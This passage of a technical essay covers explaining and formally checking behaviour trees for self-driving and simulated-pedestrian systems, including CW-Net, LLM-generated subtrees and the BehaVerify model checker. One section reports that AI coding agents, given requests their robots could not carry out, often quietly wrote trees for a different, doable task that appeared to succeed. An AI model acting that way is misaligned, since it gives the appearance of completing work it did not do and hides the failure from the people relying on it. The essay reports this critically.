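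An engineer who has a behaviour tree needs a surrogate model only for a leaf that contains a neural network. A display that shows the surrogate's explanation inside the node should label it as an approximation, because viewers would otherwise trust it as much as the status colours around it.

### CW-Net: making the planner use the explanation

A different approach is to rebuild part of the network so that its decisions have to pass through concepts people understand. Researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional did this with CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network), published in *Nature* in September 2026. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes how it works.

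1. A neural planner processes data from the car's cameras and laser sensors and forms an internal summary of the scene.
2. CW-Net, which sits in the middle of the planner, translates this summary into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist".
3. The last part of the planner has to use these concepts to choose the car's trajectory.
4. The car displays the concepts while it drives.

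The researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million examples of driving scenes with labelled concepts. Because the concepts help determine the trajectory, the researchers call the explanations causally faithful. A surrogate's explanations can't be causally faithful in this way, because a surrogate is based only on the system's behaviour as observed from outside.

*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes a test of CW-Net in a real car with a safety driver. The car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed that the cone was the cause. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped. CW-Net showed that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle that didn't exist.

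As with the mismeasured car in the crossing example, the planner's actual reason, "Approaching stopped vehicle", was false. It was useful here because the people in the car could see that the road was empty and recognise the mistake. A viewer of the crossing example could do the same only if the display showed the distance of 35 m and the viewer could tell that the car was farther away.

In another test, the car stopped whenever it approached a cyclist. The planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and a separate emergency system had braked. MIT News attributes this to a failure to detect the cyclist, while Tomov writes that the car did detect the cyclist but the planner didn't base its decision on that. In both accounts, the stop came from outside the planner. The driver had thought the planner was responding to the cyclist until CW-Net showed otherwise, and became more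 cautious around cyclists as a result.

A simulated pedestrian who stops in front of a car may have stopped because the tree selected "stop", or because a force in the motion planner pushed them back. The stop looks the same in both cases, so a viewer of the behaviour tree, like the driver, could mistake one cause for the other. The display helps only if the viewer checks whether the tree selected "stop".

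In larger online studies based on real situations from Las Vegas, people without special training also predicted the car's behaviour significantly better with CW-Net's explanations. Studies of live plan displays have mostly left out this kind of prediction test.

There are reasons to be cautious about the claim of faithfulness. Tomov, who works at Motional, helped develop the system, and the tests used an earlier experimental planner with known gaps. The researchers also trained CW-Net to imitate the original planner, and its driving performance was within 1% of leading driving algorithms. But similar average performance doesn't guarantee identical decisions, so the explanations strictly apply only to the planner with CW-Net inside it.

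Concept-based models can also use more information than their concepts express. An earlier MIT News report, from March 2026, calls this "information leakage" and explains that a model trained for the best possible performance may rely on patterns that nobody has named. The report covers such models in general and gives no evidence that CW-Net has the problem. A behaviour tree's control nodes avoid it, because a Fallback can react only to the statuses of its children. A leaf that contains a network can still have the problem.

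### When a language model writes the tree

A tree's origin can be opaque even when all its nodes are readable. *From Prompts to Pavement* (Goba, Gado and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write new branches for an automated car in CARLA. Here the vehicle under test does run a behaviour tree, which comes from the robot navigation system Nav2. When the root of that tree returns Failure, three AI agents take over. The first describes the car's front-camera image and judges whether the situation is critical. The second writes a plan in plain English, and the third turns each step into a subtree.

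In the main demonstration, a fire truck blocks the road. With the ordinary tree, the car stops and stays there. The new tree adds a branch that backs the car up and turns it round, and the car reaches its destination.

Anyone can read the new branch, but it doesn't show why the car should back up by 5 m. An example plan in the paper starts by backing up only 2 m. The third agent may have changed the number, or the plan may come from another run. Goba and colleagues also had to adjust the turning angle by hand before the manoeuvre worked, and a person repaired any subtree with faulty syntax. The finished tree doesn't show which values a model chose and which a person corrected.

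The plain-English plan fills part of this gap by recording a purpose for each branch, which is why Goba and colleagues chose plain English. But the plan depends on the first agent's description of the picture, which may be wrong. When they tested how well this agent judged whether a situation was critical, its average error was 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Always answering 0.5 would have done at least as well. They point out that this judgement matters little in their system, because the agents start only after the ordinary tree has failed. They used GPT-4o mini, which is old and small by current standards. A newer model would probably judge scenes better, but the tree would still not record why the model wrote it.

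*Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent* (Salfity, Anderson and Pryor, 2026) shows how a valid tree can serve the wrong purpose. In its experiment, an AI coding agent receives a list of a robot's skills and writes a tree for a typed request. The robot's software rejects trees that use skills outside the list. With the larger of two language models and some ready-made templates, the simulated robot completed 106 of 110 tasks.

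Salfity and colleagues also tested both models, on a simulated and a real robot, with ten requests that the robots had no skills to carry out. The models refused in only 26 of the 40 trials. In most of the others, the coding agent wrote a valid tree for a similar task that the robot could do. For example, when asked to call the lift, it might write a tree that makes the robot drive to a place and wait. Every node in that tree can succeed although nobody has called the lift, so a live display would show no failures. Only someone who knew the original request would see that anything was wrong.

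The same could happen with a pedestrian. If a test engineer asks for one who misjudges the car's speed, and the agent has no condition for misjudgement, it might write a pedestrian who ignores cars altogether. Both pedestrians might walk into the road at the same moment, but only the one who misjudges the speed tests what the engineer wanted. Storing the request and the plan with the tree would let a later reader compare them.

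### What the tree still contributes

A defender of behaviour trees can accept all these gaps and reply that a tree still shows where in the simulation to look for a fault. In the mismeasured case, the display shows that the condition succeeded, so "cross" and the order of the branches are not the immediate cause. The condition depends on two inputs, the car's distance and its speed. The engineer compares both with the simulator's own values and traces the fault to the distance, which is 35 m when it should be 45 m.

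This is an advantage over a single network that turns sensor data directly into movement. Bellone and colleagues wanted a glass box for this kind of diagnosis. CW-Net brought a similar benefit when it directed attention from the cone to an imaginary vehicle.

The reply also works for learned leaves. If the network that predicts whether a driver will give way seems at fault, the engineer can run that leaf alone on recorded situations. They can also replace it with the 4-second rule and rerun the scenario. If the pedestrian then behaves sensibly, the fault is probably in the network or its inputs, even though nobody yet knows why the network went wrong.

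The search is less successful when the fault isn't in any one node. In the late retreat, the condition, the action and the inputs are all correct, but the tree has no condition about how far the pedestrian has walked, and the node colours can't show a missing condition. Similarly, if a tester complains that the simulated pedestrian steps in front of a lorry as readily as a small car, every node may be working as designed. To find the cause, the tester needs to know that vehicle size affects when real people step out, which they would learn from watching a street or reading a field study.

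## Can a tree be checked beyond watching it run?

A live display shows one run at a time. If nothing blocks the way back to the kerb, an engineer could watch the pedestrian in the crossing example turn back from a thousand cars and never see "return to kerb" fail. The engineer would still not know what happens when the way back is blocked.

Model checking covers such cases before they occur. The engineer models the tree and its surroundings as a finite set of states and specifies every possible transition between them. A program called a model checker then examines every state the model can reach. It either proves that a given property always holds or returns a counterexample, a sequence of states that ends in a violation.

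### One property of the crossing example

Take the property that whenever a car is due in under 4 seconds, "cross" is not running. Linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about behaviour over time, expresses it as

$$\mathbf{G}\,\bigl(d < 4v \rightarrow \neg\,\text{running}(\text{cross})\bigr).$$

Here $d$ is the car's distance, $v$ is its speed, and $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step of every run". The test $d < 4v$ is the tree's rule, written without division so that it also works for a stopped car.

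The tree doesn't guarantee this, though it was meant to. The invented model below describes the crossing in plain words, with ticks half a second apart. Distances are in half-metres so that all the numbers are whole.

```
values         distance: 0 to 200 half-metres, starting at 100
               speed:    0 to 15 m/s, starting at 10
condition      succeeds if distance < 8 × speed
actions        return to kerb: Success, Failure or Running
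               cross:          Running
between ticks  the distance falls by the speed
               the speed changes by at most 1 m/s
               a new car appears once the last one has passed
```

A model checker could return this counterexample:

| | Tick 1 | Tick 2 | Tick 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of the car | 50 m | 45 m | 39.5 m |
| Speed of the car | 10 m/s | 11 m/s | 12 m/s |
| Arrival time | 5.0 s | 4.1 s | 3.3 s |
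| condition: a car arrives in under 4 seconds | Failure | Failure | Success |
| action: return to kerb | Inactive | Inactive | Failure |
| action: cross | Running | Running | Running |

The tree violates the property only when "return to kerb" fails while a car is close. The engineer could repair the tree by wrapping "return to kerb" in a decorator that turns Failure into Success. The Sequence then fails only when no car is close, and the property holds in every state.

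The repaired pedestrian is hardly safer, though. If something blocks the way back, the pedestrian now stands still in front of the car, which satisfies the property. The late retreat, in which the pedestrian turned round just short of the far kerb, satisfies it too. To rule out both cases, the engineer would need another property, such as that the pedestrian is never in the car's path when the car arrives. The model would then have to include the pedestrian's position and walking speed.

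### Writing a model for BehaVerify

*BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from Vanderbilt University that checks behaviour trees in this way. The user writes a text file containing the tree, its blackboard, its environment (the values that the tree doesn't control, such as the car's speed) and the properties to check. BehaVerify translates the file into the input language of nuXmv, an existing model checker.

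Users can draw the tree's shape in a graphical editor, but they have to write by hand what each leaf does and how the environment changes between ticks. If a value could change in several ways, they list the possibilities and nuXmv explores them all. To check CARJAN's pedestrian this way, someone would first have to turn each SPARQL query into a test on a few values with fixed limits.

How useful a proof is depends on which behaviours the model allows. If every car in the model holds a speed of 10 m/s, a proof doesn't cover a driver who accelerates. If a car may jump from 0 to 15 m/s within half a second, the checker may return counterexamples that could never happen.

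The model also simplifies time, because BehaVerify assumes that nodes return instantly and that the environment changes only between ticks. It therefore has no state for the moment in the four-tick trace when the car was already close but the tree had not yet retested the condition. So the repaired tree passes the check even though the property is briefly false on the street.

The wording of a property also matters. In one of Serbinowska and colleagues' examples, a drone flies in arbitrary directions over a grid. It is false that the drone always reaches its goal eventually, because it might fly north and south forever, but true that it always *can* still reach its goal. Similarly, a pedestrian facing an endless stream of cars may never get a gap, even though one is always possible.

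BehaVerify draws a counterexample as one picture of the tree per tick, with each node coloured by its status. Each leaf lists the values it wrote, and a box at the side shows the values at the start of the tick. The pictures resemble a recording from a live display, although the run they show has never taken place.

### Where the method stops scaling

BehaVerify calculates the outcome of a whole tick in one step, which Serbinowska and colleagues call "fastforwarding". They compared this with the more obvious method of treating each visit to a node as a separate step. The tests used artificial trees of increasing size and allowed up to five minutes per check.

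| Nodes | One step per node visit | One step per tick |
|---|---|---|
| 71 | 0.62 s | 0.02 s |
| 263 | 53.03 s | 0.11 s |
| 519 | over 5 minutes | 0.24 s |
| 2,055 | over 5 minutes | 2.24 s |

These times are for a property in computation tree logic, which can express claims about what remains possible. Checking a property in linear temporal logic took 154 seconds on the largest tree.

These artificial trees used only a counter and a true-or-false variable. A more realistic tree for a surveying drone had just over 30 nodes, and checking that the drone stayed below a height limit took 87 seconds. Tracking the drone's position in three dimensions gave the model about 7.5 million reachable states. Checking time therefore depends less on the number of nodes than on the number of variables and the range of values each can take.

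Traffic is difficult to check because each added car multiplies the number of possible states, a problem known as state-space explosion. With one car, the model of the crossing has 201 possible distances and 16 possible speeds, or 3,216 combinations. A second car raises this to about 10 million and a third to about 33 billion. nuXmv handles many states together, so the running time need not grow as fast, but a busy junction would still need a much coarser model.

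Rewriting the tree can make it faster to check. When Serbinowska and colleagues moved the drone's memory from the control nodes to the blackboard, the height check took half a second instead of 87 seconds.

BehaVerify can also check some trees whose leaves contain neural networks. Serbinowska and colleagues tested two networks that steered a drone around 22 obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid. The first had perfect accuracy on its training data, and the second had 99.95%. Each network's input was four whole numbers, so BehaVerify ran it on all 10,000 combinations and stored the outputs in a table. The drone always avoided the obstacles with either network, but with the second it could stop and never reach its goal.

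The result doesn't explain any of the network's choices. The table works only for small inputs, and a camera image has far too many possible values for it. The experiments did not use the tool's other modes, which represent the network as formulas.

### The same tree under different rules

A proof also depends on how the software runs the tree. Ghiorzi and Tacchella (2024) found in *Execution Semantics of Behavior Trees in Robotics Applications* that even the names of the basic nodes are used inconsistently. In BehaviorTree.CPP, the kind of Fallback used in the crossing example is called "ReactiveFallback", while the plain "Fallback" has memory, so it resumes at the child that was running.

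If someone copied the crossing example into BehaviorTree.CPP with a plain Fallback, the pedestrian would behave differently. "Cross" returns Running on the first tick, so each later tick goes directly to it and the condition isn't checked again until the crossing is over. The pedestrian therefore keeps crossing in front of the car, and the repaired tree violates the property that it satisfies under the example's original rules.

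Serbinowska and colleagues found a similar fault in the surveying drone's tree from Ingrand's (2025) *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics*. They rebuilt the tree in BehaVerify and checked whether the drone lands when its battery is critical. In one case, the tree resumed a running branch and skipped the battery checks, and the drone did not land. Their copy isn't exact, because BehaVerify follows the rules of py_trees and Ingrand's tool follows those of BehaviorTree.CPP, but they attribute the fault to the tree itself. A model checker tests only the properties it is given, and Ingrand's own checks had not included this one.

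### What happens to an interrupted action

In the textbook account, an action ends when it stops receiving ticks, but the software that moves a robot usually keeps running until it receives a stop command. Some libraries therefore send a second signal, called "halt". Ghiorzi and Tacchella list several points that lack consensus, including how long an action may take to halt and how an idle node should respond to the signal.

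Two libraries could treat the interrupted "cross" differently. For example, a pedestrian might be 2 m across a 6 m road when a car makes them return to the kerb. Once the car passes, "cross" gets ticks again. A library that discarded the interrupted action would restart "cross" with 6 m to go. One that only paused it might resume with 4 m to go, so the pedestrian would stop 2 m short of the far kerb.

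*Improving the Parallel Execution of Behavior Trees* (2018) proposes separate routines for an action that the tree no longer needs and an action that has to wait. If a library sends no signal, the pedestrian may keep walking while the display marks "cross" as inactive. *On the Implementation of Behavior Trees in Robotics* (2021) makes the action's designer responsible for stopping it safely.

The order of events matters too. In Ghiorzi and Tacchella's description, a reactive Fallback ticks the new action first and halts the old one only after the new one has returned Running. "Return to kerb" and "cross" therefore run together briefly, with a car less than 4 seconds away. Whether this violates the property depends on whether the model includes the states within a tick or only the state at its end. One proposed safeguard is to check whether the new action needs to run and, if so, stop the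 old one before starting it.

Ghiorzi, Henkel and colleagues (2024) expanded the paper under the same title and replaced the informal rules with program code. In their version, the halt signal goes only to nodes that are not idle, and the tree waits until the action has stopped. They leave the brief overlap as an open problem.

Ingrand settles some of these questions by making the designer choose. When a control node has finished but one of its branches is still running, the node can either halt that branch or wait for it to end. If the designer chose to wait for the interrupted "cross", the pedestrian would finish walking across in front of the car.

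Ingrand's tool also uses the same formal model to check and run the tree, which reduces the risk that checking and execution follow different rules. Its live display has a separate colour, purple, for a running node that its parent has halted. On the fourth tick of the earlier trace, "cross" would therefore be purple, not grey.

### A model checker inside a robot's planner

BehaVerify checks a tree before it runs. Chandler (2025), in *Model Checking for Trustworthy Reasoning in Autonomous Driving*, instead built a model checker into the planner of a small wheeled robot for use while driving. The robot doesn't run a behaviour tree. It drives straight until its laser scanner detects an obstacle, then plans up to four steps, each a straight stretch or a 90-degree turn.

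To plan, the robot builds a model of its immediate surroundings with only 15 states. The checker then tests the claim that no safe sequence of steps leads to open space. If the claim is false, the checker returns such a sequence as a counterexample, and the robot carries it out.

Chandler compared this planner with a simple controller that reacts to one obstacle at a time. Each controller was run 45 times in a dead end, where the simple controller had three collisions and the planner had none. That difference could be chance, but the planner's routes out were also significantly shorter. In two five-minute sessions in a larger pen, the simple controller had six collisions and the planner had none. Planning took at most 22 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, and the target was 100 milliseconds. A later version that also steered towards a goal took longer when the goal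 was farther away, and sometimes exceeded the target.

This method avoids state-space explosion because it considers only what the scanner detects at that moment, but it gives no assurance about situations the robot hasn't met yet. One advantage for explanation is that the model marks the places the robot could reach as safe or unsafe, so a display could show that a left turn was blocked. An inactive node in a behaviour tree, by contrast, may never have been evaluated. Chandler regards the method as explainable but did not build such explanations.

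### The gap between the model and the street

Chandler, Porr and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*, add an informal proof that no obstacle can enter a safety zone around the robot while it drives straight. The proof assumes that nothing else moves, that sensor and motor errors stay within limits, and that the robot watches a strip ahead as wide as the safety zone. The robot they tested watched a narrower strip so that it could pass through tight gaps. The robot had no collisions, but the proof didn't apply to it.

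They also tried the planner on a second robot with a different scanner. In one of nine runs, the robot avoided an obstacle that didn't exist. The planner had worked correctly, but the scanner had reported "ghost" points, possibly caused by dust.

A proof about the crossing example has the same weakness if the tree receives a wrong distance. The engineer can put the error into the model by giving the car a true distance $d$ and a received distance $\hat d$ that differ by at most $e$. The checker would then find runs in which the pedestrian walks on although the car is really less than 4 seconds away. Changing the condition to

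$$\hat d < 4v + e$$

removes them, because $\hat d$ is never more than $d + e$. With an error of up to 10 m, the pedestrian would turn back from a car at 10 m/s whenever it appeared to be less than 50 m away. They would also turn back from some cars that were far enough away, and the proof would still fail for an error of 11 m.

A proof establishes that no run of the model violates the property, which watching runs can't do. But the proof can't show that a particular run in the simulator stays within the model's assumptions. A live display that prints the true distance next to the received one could help by warning the engineer when the two differ by more than 10 m.
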